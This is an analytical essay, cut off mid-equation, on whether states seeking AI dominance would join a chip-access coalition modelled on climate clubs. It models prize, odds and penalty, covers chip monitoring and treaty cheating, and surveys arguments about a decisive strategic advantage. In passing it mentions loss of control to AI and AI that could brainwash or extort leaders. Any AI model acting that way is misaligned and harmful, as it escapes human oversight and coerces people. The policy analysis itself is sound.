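# Would states that seek AI dominance accept limits in exchange for chips? Strategic stakes and denied inputs in the decision to join an AI coalition

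## The climate club and the proposals to copy it for AI

A climate club is a group of countries that agree to cut their carbon emissions and penalise countries that stay out, usually with a tariff on their goods. The economist William Nordhaus worked out the best-known version in 2015, after voluntary climate treaties had done little to reduce emissions. Since 2023, several writers on AI governance have proposed a similar bargain between states. Members would accept limits on developing the most advanced AI systems, such as safety rules, inspection or caps on training. Outsiders would lose access to what those systems need, above all the specialised chips used to train and run them.

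Whether a state would take this bargain depends on what it thinks it would give up by joining. For a climate club, economists can estimate that loss in dollars, and at moderate levels of ambition their estimates strongly favour joining. A government that expects the leader in AI to lead in military or economic power as well would see itself as giving up much more. The climate models are still a useful starting point because they show which quantities must be large and which small for a club to be stable.

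### Why climate treaties without penalties stay small

A country benefits from other countries' cuts in carbon dioxide emissions whether or not it helps pay for them, so it has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Economists call this free-riding. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives a formula for the size of the problem. Let γ be the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and let θ be a country's share of world output. A country acting alone counts only the damage to itself, so it sets its carbon price at θγ, while the efficient price is γ. In a world of ten equal countries, each would price carbon at a tenth of the efficient level. With countries of their actual sizes, the formula gives a world average of about 12 per cent of that level.

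Treaties without penalties improve on this only a little. If two countries sign one, each takes into account the damage its emissions do to the other and raises its carbon price, and both end up better off. But each additional member pushes the coalition's price further above what any member would choose for itself. This makes leaving more tempting, since a country that leaves still gets most of the benefit of the others' emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's algebra for identical countries, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. Ten such countries would form five pairs, with an average carbon price one-fifth of the efficient one. He calls this tendency of climate coalitions to be either small or shallow the "small coalition paradox."

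Nordhaus also tested the idea on a real treaty, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which bound a group of mostly rich countries to emission targets and had no penalty for staying out. He started his simulation model from that group of countries, and every run ended with no cooperation.

### The club and its tariff

Nordhaus asks why military alliances and trade agreements hold together while climate treaties do not. He sets four conditions for a successful club. There must be some good that the members can share. Each member must be better off in the club, even after paying its dues. The members must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders while losing little themselves. And membership must be stable, meaning that no member wants to leave.

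In his design, members agree on a target carbon price, say $25 a ton, which each must reach at home through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers.

Nordhaus deliberately sets the tariff without regard to how much carbon went into the goods, because a duty on the carbon in traded goods would miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would hardly affect American coal plants. A general tariff is an external penalty, meaning one unconnected with the matter under regulation, and he can set it as high as participation requires. Small tariffs also tend to benefit the country that levies them, so members gain by carrying out the threat. Most sanctions, by contrast, hurt the sender too. His example is European sanctions on Russian energy, which raise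 energy prices in Europe. A ban on chip exports also hurts the sender, since the seller loses the sale.

Nordhaus works through the choice for the United States, with a target price of $25 and all other high-income countries already in the club. Without a tariff, joining would lose the country $8.2 billion a year. It would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions instead of $0.3 billion, and would avoid only $3.4 billion more in climate damage. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion a year in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion, because it would levy the tariff on the countries still outside. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out. The $36.7 billion would shrink as the remaining countries joined and stopped paying the tariff, but the $15.6 billion penalty alone is nearly twice the $8.2 billion net cost of joining.

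### Where participation fails

The full exercise covers 15 regions and 44 versions of the club, one for each combination of four target carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. No region joins at any target price when the tariff is zero. With a tariff above zero, the number of regions that join depends heavily on the target price.

| Target price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | What happens as the tariff rises |
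| --- | --- | --- |
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions join even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | Six regions stay out at 1%; all join from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | About three regions join at 2%, in shifting coalitions; at 5% the club captures over 90% of the possible gains; at 6% two regions are still out |
| $100 | 72% | About four regions join at 9%, in shifting coalitions; some stay out even at 10% |

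The last row matters most for AI. At medium tariffs, a club that aims for a carbon price of $100 achieves a lower global average price than one that aims for $50, because most countries would rather pay the tariff than join. With so few members imposing it, the tariff costs them little.

A large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would have to raise its carbon price from $2.50 to $25 to join a $25 club, and from $10 to $100 to join a $100 club. In Nordhaus's basic model, the cost of abatement rises with the square of the cut, so quadrupling the price quadruples the cut and multiplies the cost by sixteen. The harm from the tariff stays the same, because it depends on trade, not carbon.

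The same reason explains why some regions join more often than others. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the forty versions with a tariff, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. The regions that join less often are mostly those whose economies burn a lot of carbon per dollar of output, which makes cutting emissions expensive.

These results come from a model, and Nordhaus offers them as an extended example, not a draft treaty. He assumes that outsiders do not retaliate with tariffs of their own and that the game lasts a single period, and both assumptions help the club. The second is awkward because an efficient climate policy needs a carbon price that rises over time, and his club breaks down at high prices. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus 2021) addresses this with a model of many periods. Its working-paper version, *Climate Club Futures*, starts from the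 finding that single-period models suggested limits on how strong a club could be and made deep cuts look hard to reach.

*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) includes retaliation and models world trade in much more detail, with 18 industries and 19 countries and regions. A core group moves first, members set the tariffs and export taxes that serve them best against outsiders, and outsiders retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour searched for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join. With the European Union alone as the core, that price is $36 a ton and world emissions fall by 13.4 per cent. Adding the United States to the core raises the price to $53 and the cut to 18.6 per cent. Adding China as well raises the price to $89 and the cut to 28 per cent, about two-thirds of the 41 per cent that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would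 achieve. Carbon taxes at the border, without a club, deliver only 3.4 per cent of what full cooperation would add.

So the club survives retaliation, and at high prices it does better than in Nordhaus's version. There is still a ceiling, which depends on how much the founders' combined market is worth to everyone else. This also explains the order in which countries join. With Europe and the United States as founders and a price of $53, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round because they trade heavily with the founders. China joins only in the fifth, when most of its other trading partners are already members.

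In *What Is a Climate Club?*, Lashkaripour describes later work with Farrokhi and Taheri in which a global fund raises the highest carbon price the club can sustain to about $119 a ton by redistributing revenue to countries where emissions cuts are expensive. He concludes that, as in all these models, the penalty must make staying outside cost more than joining, even for the countries that find joining hardest. When it does, every country joins and the members never have to levy the tariff.

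### Why chips are the usual choice

An AI club needs something to limit and something to withhold, and the proposals mostly use compute for both. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. The limits apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Governments would rather regulate models by their capabilities, but they often learn these only after training. With a FLOP threshold, they can identify which projects to examine before training begins.

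States outside the coalition could lose advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them, cloud computing (the rental of chips in somebody else's data centre) and access to the strongest models. Chips get the most attention, largely because so few companies can make them. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the process needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares many steps in this supply chain, which have between one and three manufacturers, with the sensitive goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the body of states that coordinates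 nuclear export controls, which each have between 6 and 59.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. A state can't easily avoid the controls by stockpiling, because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years and a developer has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. The controls can also be narrow, because the chips they cover make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

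This is a good case for chips as something that members can withhold. It assumes, as Belfield openly states, that more compute will remain the main source of better AI. If better algorithms accounted for more of the progress, or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites, he thinks the argument for governing AI through chips would be much weaker. Chips also differ in kind from Nordhaus's tariff, because a state that loses them loses part of its ability to develop AI, which is the activity being regulated.

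### Three proposals

The earliest of the three comes closest to ordinary trade regulation. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization oversees how states regulate their airlines. To qualify, a state would have to adopt the common standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. One version of the standards would require licences for three things:

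- models trained with more than a set amount of compute (10^24 FLOP is the example)
- companies that train models above some level of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 data-centre chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects

Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and would stop exporting chips and other inputs to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest making this enforcement itself a condition of certification. Sanctions usually weaken because each state would rather leave the punishing to others. Under this rule, a state that wanted to relax enforcement against an outsider would have to get the regulations changed or risk losing its own certification. They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if one key market left, others might follow.

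The proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes whatever a state builds under its own direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services, on the grounds that military arms control will be slower and harder. This is a sensible way to get a regulator started, but it means that a government that wants AI mainly for military power could join, keep its access to chips and continue developing military AI.

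O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, is named after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. Members would make three commitments. First, they would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, including by testing for dangerous capabilities before release and monitoring large compute providers. Second, the members that gain most from AI would share the benefits, for example through subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. Third, all members would coordinate export controls so that nonmembers could not build or obtain high-risk systems. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

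Sharing benefits compensates states for the burden of the other two commitments, as the redistribution fund does in the later climate models. O'Keefe warns that a state could take the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then leave, better equipped to compete than when it joined. A climate fund does not face this problem to the same degree. He also acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds such systems itself, or that favours its national champions for security reasons, would have to restrain itself. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the plan would be "seriously weakened" unless China became a member.

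Belfield models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which parties may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether states comply. Members would regulate frontier training at home, track their advanced chips, and refuse to export large quantities of them to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later came into compliance could start buying again.

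Belfield would build this up in four phases. The first is a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identifier, which could begin with reports from only six companies. The second adds records of who is responsible for each chip at every stage, with random audits to catch diversion. In the third, chips would carry hardware security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency only in the fourth phase. The scheme needs active support from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

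He acknowledges that denial gives outsiders a reason to smuggle chips, find ways to train with less compute and develop their own chips, though in 2024 he judged that smuggling was small in scale and self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. He also warns that states without the required regulation, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, might resent a two-class system, and that China might see denial as another hostile act. He thinks the agency is more likely to start without China than with it.

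Belfield responds that the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, whatever China does about safety, and that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get the restrictions loosened. This is a fair point, and it shows how his proposal differs from the climate club. Nordhaus's tariff works best as a threat that members never carry out. But China is already denied advanced chips, so an AI club would offer it relief from a penalty to which it has had years to adjust.

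### The assumption behind all three

Each of these proposals assumes that the burden of joining is small compared with the penalty for staying out. Trager and colleagues expect the threat of losing AI markets to give every state a reason to join, and think developing states could join cheaply, especially if the new organisation did the monitoring for them. Belfield argues that regulation would cost developers a small fraction of what they already spend on development, and that states that never liked the regime would still want the chips. O'Keefe would compensate members for part of the burden. The proposals rely on judgement rather than on a model of participation like Nordhaus's.

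The judgement seems reasonable for a state that mainly wants to use AI, if the limits are licences, safety tests and audits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have a coalition of states accept limits far stricter than these. Stricter limits would be a greater burden, just as a $100 carbon price is a greater burden than a $25 one. A state that hopes to lead in AI also has something to lose that the climate models leave out. Countries in those models care about their own income, and none gains power over the others by emitting the most carbon. A government that believes leading in AI brings such power could lose its chance at it by accepting limits. If it values that chance enough, it will stay out and go without the chips, as most regions in Nordhaus's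 model stay out and pay the tariff when the carbon price is $100.

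## When joining pays: the prize, the odds and the penalty

How much is "enough" depends on the size of the prize, the state's odds of winning it without the inputs, and how much the state would lose in ordinary life by going without them. A short calculation combining these factors shows where the logic of a climate tariff applies to AI and where it fails. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

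### The condition for joining

Let 1 be the value a state places on membership under the limits, including its income, security and standing among other states. If it stays out and wins the prize, its position is worth V on the same scale, so V = 5 means that the government values leading in AI five times as much as membership. The probability that it wins from outside, after the coalition has cut off its inputs, is q. The ordinary loss from denial, such as slower growth, more expensive computing and worse commercial AI, is D, measured as a share of the value of membership.

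Assume for now that members keep to the limits while the outsider races. Nobody else can then win the prize, and an outsider that fails ends up where a member is, less the ordinary loss. So with probability q the outsider gets V, and with probability 1 − q it gets 1 − D. On average, staying out is worth

qV + (1 − q)(1 − D).

Joining is worth 1, and it pays when 1 is the larger number. The second term multiplies out to 1 − q − D(1 − q). The 1s on each side cancel, which leaves D(1 − q) > q(V − 1), or

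D > q(V − 1) / (1 − q).

The numerator is the gamble's average gain, which is the gain from winning (V − 1) times the chance of winning. The denominator is needed because an outsider in this set-up suffers the ordinary loss only if its gamble fails.

Take V = 5. If the odds outside are 0.05, D has to be about 0.21, so the state must stand to lose about a fifth of everything it has. That would be a very harsh penalty, but it is at least possible. If the odds are 0.3, D has to be 1.71, and no state can lose more than everything. (If the outsider paid the penalty even when it won, the figure would be 1.2, which is still too much.)

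| Value of the prize (V) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 3.86 | 9.00 |

The cells show how large D must be before joining is the better choice. D cannot exceed 1, so where the figure is 1 or more, no penalty is large enough. When D is 1, a failed outsider has nothing left, and staying out is worth qV. Once qV reaches 1, the prize is therefore worth any penalty, in the sense that the state does at least as well outside however large D is. This happens at odds of one in five when V = 5, and one in ten when V = 10.

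Real coalitions would run into this problem sooner, because no chip embargo takes away everything a country has. Suppose the largest D they can impose is 0.1. The condition rearranges to q < D / (V − 1 + D), so for V = 5, joining is worthwhile only if q is below about 2.4 per cent.

The closest published version of this condition is in Aarne and Petrie's (2025) *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of agreements that would rely on tamper-resistant devices inside AI chips. They set the value of life under the agreement at 1 and of losing the race at 0, then work out when a member would secretly break the rules. A member has no reason to cheat if the value of winning, multiplied by the probability of winning and the probability that the race does not end in catastrophe, is less than 1. With no risk of catastrophe, this is the qV < 1 boundary.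 They apply the same inequality to the decision to join, which they treat as another round of the same game in which one side may start well ahead.

Aarne and Petrie think 1.5 is a reasonable value for winning, compared with 2 to 10 for a state that values territory and other resources strictly in proportion to their amount. At 1.5, a state with 0.3 odds of winning joins if it would otherwise lose about a fifth of what it has. At 10, odds of 0.1 are enough to keep it out permanently. They acknowledge that their own result is sensitive to this value, and write that breaking the agreement becomes "extremely tempting" at 2 or more.

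V also depends on how much a state keeps when it joins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers considering a pause in frontier AI. In its illustrative version, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4, and countries that cooperate split the control evenly. Before any losses or risks, cooperation is worth 3 and sole control 5, so V on the scale used here is only about 1.7. If joining meant giving up all influence over the outcome, V would be 5 with the same values. Gan says that no evidence guides these values. No evidence guides the values of V in the table either.

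### External and internal penalties

Nordhaus distinguishes two ways to punish a country that will not cooperate. With an internal penalty, the other countries can only change how they play the game they are already in, as in tit-for-tat, where they respond to one country's pollution by polluting too. An external penalty, such as his general tariff, changes the payoffs from outside the game.

He thinks internal penalties work badly for climate change because they also hurt the countries that impose them. A group of countries that abandons its emissions cuts to punish one defector suffers from the extra warming itself, which makes the threat very unattractive, especially when the defector is small. A tariff avoids this problem by restricting the defector's trade instead. Most countries benefit so much from the world trading system that the threat of losing a little of it can outweigh the cost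 of cutting emissions.

Both types of penalty exist for AI. A general tariff on an outsider's goods would be an external penalty. It would raise D but leave q unchanged, unless it made the country much poorer. The internal penalty would be for members to drop the limits and start racing too. This threat is more serious between two contenders than among many polluters, since each contender is large enough for its choice to change the other's prospects. But carrying out this threat would bring back the race that members joined to avoid.

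A chip embargo costs the outsider ordinary income, as a tariff does, but it also takes away the means of winning. It therefore raises the penalty, D, and lowers the odds of winning, q, so it doesn't fit neatly into either type.

### How denial lowers the odds

In *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, the political scientist Tyler Kustra writes that most earlier models of sanctions assume a government gets a fixed benefit from a policy that others dislike. Sanctions add a cost, and the government gives up the policy if the cost exceeds the benefit. Nordhaus's tariff works this way. Kustra adds that a policy also takes resources, as a nuclear weapons programme takes fissile material. Sanctions that make those resources scarcer can limit what a government does even if they don't persuade it to give up the policy. American sanctions, for instance, reduced Cuba's support for foreign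 communist governments and rebels without ending it.

A sender can gain from such a constraint even if the target never gives in. This may be why 34 per cent of cases in a large dataset of sanctions that Kustra cites began without a prior threat. *New Analytical Categories for Assessing EU Sanctions* likewise separates sanctions that constrain a target from those that aim to change its behaviour or send a signal. A coalition might have good reason to withhold chips from a contender even if it never expects the contender to join.

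An example shows how much the constraint can matter. Suppose a state has V = 5 and D = 0.1, and its odds of winning are 0.3 while it can buy chips freely and 0.1 once it cannot. Before denial, racing is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. After denial, it is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31. The state loses 0.89, of which 0.8 comes from its worse odds. A tariff with the same D and no effect on the odds would have lowered the value of racing by only 0.07.

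The loss from worse odds also grows with the prize. If V is 10 instead of 5, the state loses 1.8 instead of 0.8 from the same fall in the odds. This weakens the argument that high stakes alone make an AI club hopeless, because a state that cares more about winning also loses more when it is denied the means to win. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) lists dependency as one reason for a government to treat a technology as strategic, and chips made abroad are an obvious case.

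The decision to join therefore depends on how far q, the odds outside the coalition, falls. In principle, thorough enough denial can outweigh a prize of any finite size, but q has to fall further as the prize grows. With D at 0.1, q has to fall below 2.4 per cent for V = 5 and below about 1.1 per cent for V = 10.

Losing chips will also probably lower q by less than the number lost suggests. Kustra finds that sanctions are certain to reduce a policy only if they affect nothing but the price of the resources it uses. If they also make consumer goods more expensive, the government may respond by spending more on the policy. Countries use advanced AI chips both to run commercial services and to train frontier models. A government that loses half its supply can therefore move many of the remaining chips from the services to the frontier project. Its citizens then bear most of the shortage, which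 raises D, while q falls only a little.

### What chips are worth to a member

In the example above, denial reduced the value of staying out by 0.89, nearly as much as the total value of joining, which was 1. Staying out was still worth 1.31, so denial did not change the state's decision.

This happens because joining would not restore the 0.8 that the state lost through worse odds. Under strict limits, a member gets chips on condition that it does not use them to seek dominance, so its odds of winning the prize are zero, compared with 0.1 outside. Membership restores only the ordinary loss, which was the small part of the damage, so the chips on offer are worth least to the state that most wants to win.

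A coalition can offer its members chips but tightly limit how they use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would let members buy AI chips by default and deny them to outsiders by default. It describes the right to make and own chips, without a protective response from other states, as a "positive incentive to join". But the treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model that was near the frontier in 2025. It would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and better general-purpose training methods. Inspectors could require slow connections between chips, so that a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing,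 the owner would have to switch them off.

This package is still valuable to a government that wants AI in its hospitals and offices, because the government can keep running existing models and the treaty makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. It offers almost nothing to a government that wants to build stronger AI than anyone else has. The draft also weakens ordinary users' incentive to join, because outsiders could still rent monitored chips in members' data centres. Its commentary suggests that members could close this route if necessary, but they would have to weigh the higher D against losing sight of what the outsider was doing with the computing power it rented.

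*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, expects shared AI resources to attract mainly states that are not at the forefront. This agrees with the condition for joining, because when q is zero, the right-hand side is also zero and any ordinary loss is a reason to join. The review also cites a suggestion that sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. That seems right for a government whose interest in AI is commercial, since it could sell to more customers without breaking any limit on training, but sharing offers much less to a government that wants military superiority.

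### Lighter limits, and members that cheat

This result holds only if the limits are strict and members obey them. If the limits are light, a larger prize can make joining more attractive. Suppose members may build frontier AI as fast as they like, provided they hold licences and pass safety tests. The race then continues among members, and a state can lose it whether or not it joins. If losing leaves a state with nothing and the odds of winning are still 0.3 with chips and 0.1 without them, then with V = 5 membership is worth 1.5, less the cost of licences and tests, and staying out is worth at most 0.5. With V = 10, those figures rise to 3 and 1.

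A contender therefore has a strong reason to join this kind of club, and the more it wants to win, the stronger the reason. Trager, O'Keefe and Belfield propose arrangements closer to this kind of club than to the strict treaty, which makes their confidence in chips as an inducement easier to defend. Because Trager's plan exempts military AI, membership could improve a state's odds of winning. But a club that attracts contenders this way doesn't end the race for dominance or remove anyone's reason to compete, though it can make the race safer, which may be worth a lot.

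Distrust, by contrast, makes joining less attractive. A state with V = 5, q = 0.05 and D = 0.25 would narrowly prefer to join if members kept their word, since staying out is worth 0.96. But if it thinks there is at least a 13 per cent chance that another member will cheat, win the prize in secret and leave everyone else with nothing, it does better outside. Successful cheating would ruin an outsider too, but staying out gives the state some chance of winning first, which it would give up by joining and obeying the limits.

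Gan models cheating in more detail. If either power refuses the agreement, both race. After allowing for development costs and the risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats by advancing secretly gets 3.2 if its rival fails to respond in time, and the rival gets 0.6. Monitoring reduces the payoff from restraint, so each country accepts the agreement only if that payoff stays above 1.0. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by about 0.86, to 1.64, so both accept.

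Monitoring needs only a 32 per cent chance of exposing a secret advance in time, because a country that gets caught falls back to the open race and loses the gains from restraint. The threat to resume racing is believable in Gan's example, since the wronged country recovers strategic value of 1.2 at an added cost and risk of 0.8. But at that level of monitoring, 68 per cent of attempts to cheat would succeed. The agreement holds because a country gains nothing on average by cheating, and a government would have to trust its rival to see it the same way.

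A state might also join intending to cheat later, if it expected better odds from that than from staying out. To guard against this, the draft superintelligence treaty has no presumption of approval for sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, and requires its Executive Council to approve each sale by consensus. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own supply chain, withdraw, and keep making chips long after any it had bought were out of date. The precaution is sensible, but it removes another benefit of joining for a contender that joins in good faith.

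### What expected value leaves out

The calculation assumes that a government weighs every outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average. But people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. If a government counted every loss double, the D needed at V = 5 and q = 0.05 would fall from 0.21 to about 0.11, and joining would look better. This holds only if the government treats membership, with its supply of chips, as the starting point. A government that already thinks leadership is within its grasp would see the limits as the loss, and loss aversion would keep it out. A government that has gone without the best chips for several years may no longer feel their absence as a loss.

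Averages are also a poor guide to the choices of a state that fears for its survival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that states care mainly about survival, prosperity or their position in the international system. Combining these into a single V treats them as things a government would trade for one another at a fixed rate, which some governments would not do. A government that feared conquest most might accept a much lower average outcome to make conquest less likely. That would give it a reason to join if it trusted the members. Otherwise it would stay out even with poor odds of winning, because its own AI programme would protect it against a member that cheated.

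The decision also depends on how bad losing would be. Aarne and Petrie give defeat by a rival the same value as nuclear war or the loss of control to AI, but admit that this is probably unrealistic, since states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI systems. If a defeated state keeps something, racing is less frightening and the agreement is harder to sustain. This case corresponds to a D well below 1 in the joining condition.

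Whether joining pays also depends on whose gains and losses count. Nordhaus assumes that countries maximise national welfare. He deliberately leaves out partisan, ideological and short-sighted behaviour, although he grants that history is full of it. Kustra also treats each government as a single actor. But a leader whose hold on power depends on national prestige may value the prize far above what it is worth to the population, while the population bears most of D.

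Redistribution can weaken the penalty further. In *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution*, Davis (2019) uses a formal model to show that sanctions on particular groups lose much of their advantage when the government can cheaply move money to those groups. A chip embargo falls first on AI companies and their customers, who are best placed to lobby for joining. A government with a strong tax system can subsidise them at everyone else's expense, which leaves fewer influential people with a reason to complain even if the country is no better off.

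V, q and D are all a government's own estimates. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about the danger of AI, arguing that a state's decision depends on how large it perceives that danger to be. A government with V = 5 and D = 0.1 should join if its true odds outside the coalition are 2 per cent. If its advisers tell it that the odds are 20 per cent, no penalty will persuade it to join.

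## How large states believe the prize to be

The V in the joining condition depends on what a government thinks it could do with a lead in AI. Some writers expect that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could dominate every other state. Others expect the leader to have faster growth and better weapons for a few years, until its rivals catch up. V might be 10 or more on the first view and barely above 1 on the second. American politicians often talk as if they held the first view, but neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to spend public money as if it did.

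### From a research lead to domination

The first view's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the leader might be able to keep such an advantage indefinitely.

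The best-known application to the United States and China is *The Free World Must Prevail*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He argues that AI will take over AI research and speed it up, and that a small lead will then grow into a large one, which the leader will turn into military power.

The first step works only if each improvement in AI speeds up research more than the growing scarcity of easy ideas slows it down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites evidence of diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, but grants that better algorithms might escape this limit. Events since then have favoured Aschenbrenner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing, but says the feedback from AI to AI research has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering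 now relies on coding agents.

The second step requires the leader to advance faster than its rivals can copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture progress as a series of capability levels. If a single level gave its owner dominance over everyone below it, the smallest lead would be enough. But dominance might require a lead as large as level 30 over level 15, and a follower has several ways to avoid falling that far behind. It can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models or steal their weights. Observers generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, where only the top level would stop the most capable state attackers. A follower can also use sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if rivals can see early that a project will bring a decisive military advantage, they can interfere before it does.

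Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a leader can win without any sudden jump. A reader's reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay discussed below, draws on that argument. People spy, leak and imitate at ordinary human speed, so if a leader progresses at 100 times the normal rate, copying will not speed up to match. This is persuasive about slow imitation but less so about theft because, as Aschenbrenner warns, a rival that stole an automated AI researcher could start an acceleration of its own.

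Aschenbrenner's model for the third step is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could open a similar gap. At ten times the normal pace, matching the Gulf War gap would take two or three years. He also thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but that would require much faster progress.

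A state also has to build the weapons, a problem the political scientist James Fearon discusses in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with each other, and then an army has to learn to use the drones. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of this delay by automating the factories, so his timetable depends on robotics as well as AI research.

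He thinks arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because each side could break out and win, and would fear that the other was about to. He adds that climate treaties have gone badly, even though they address a much easier problem.

### The nuclear obstacle

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but the states most likely to lead in AI have them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, therefore distinguishes two sizes of prize. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly", the only one of the two that fits Bostrom's definition, would no longer have to fear those weapons and would have its rivals at its mercy.

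Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI would probably let a state defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Fearon doubts that any state could rely on a disarming strike, which has to work the first time against an enormous number of targets and can't be rehearsed at full scale. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or choose its moves at random. If missile defence became very good, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure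 against invasion. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, he compares it to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

He is less sure about stranger possibilities, and admits he doesn't know what a country could do if AI could brainwash or extort its leaders. He also sees little value in defining superintelligence, since it is assumed to be something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues object that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine.

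Still, the argument about testing is strong. A president who ordered a disarming strike would be risking several cities on a system that had never been used, however clever its designer. That risk protects only states that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them. Other states could still face subnuclear dominance, which would be a very large prize by historical standards for the state that achieved it.

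### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might also become dominant by growing. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson starts from the idea that output could buy more AI and robot labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. In the simple equation he uses, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

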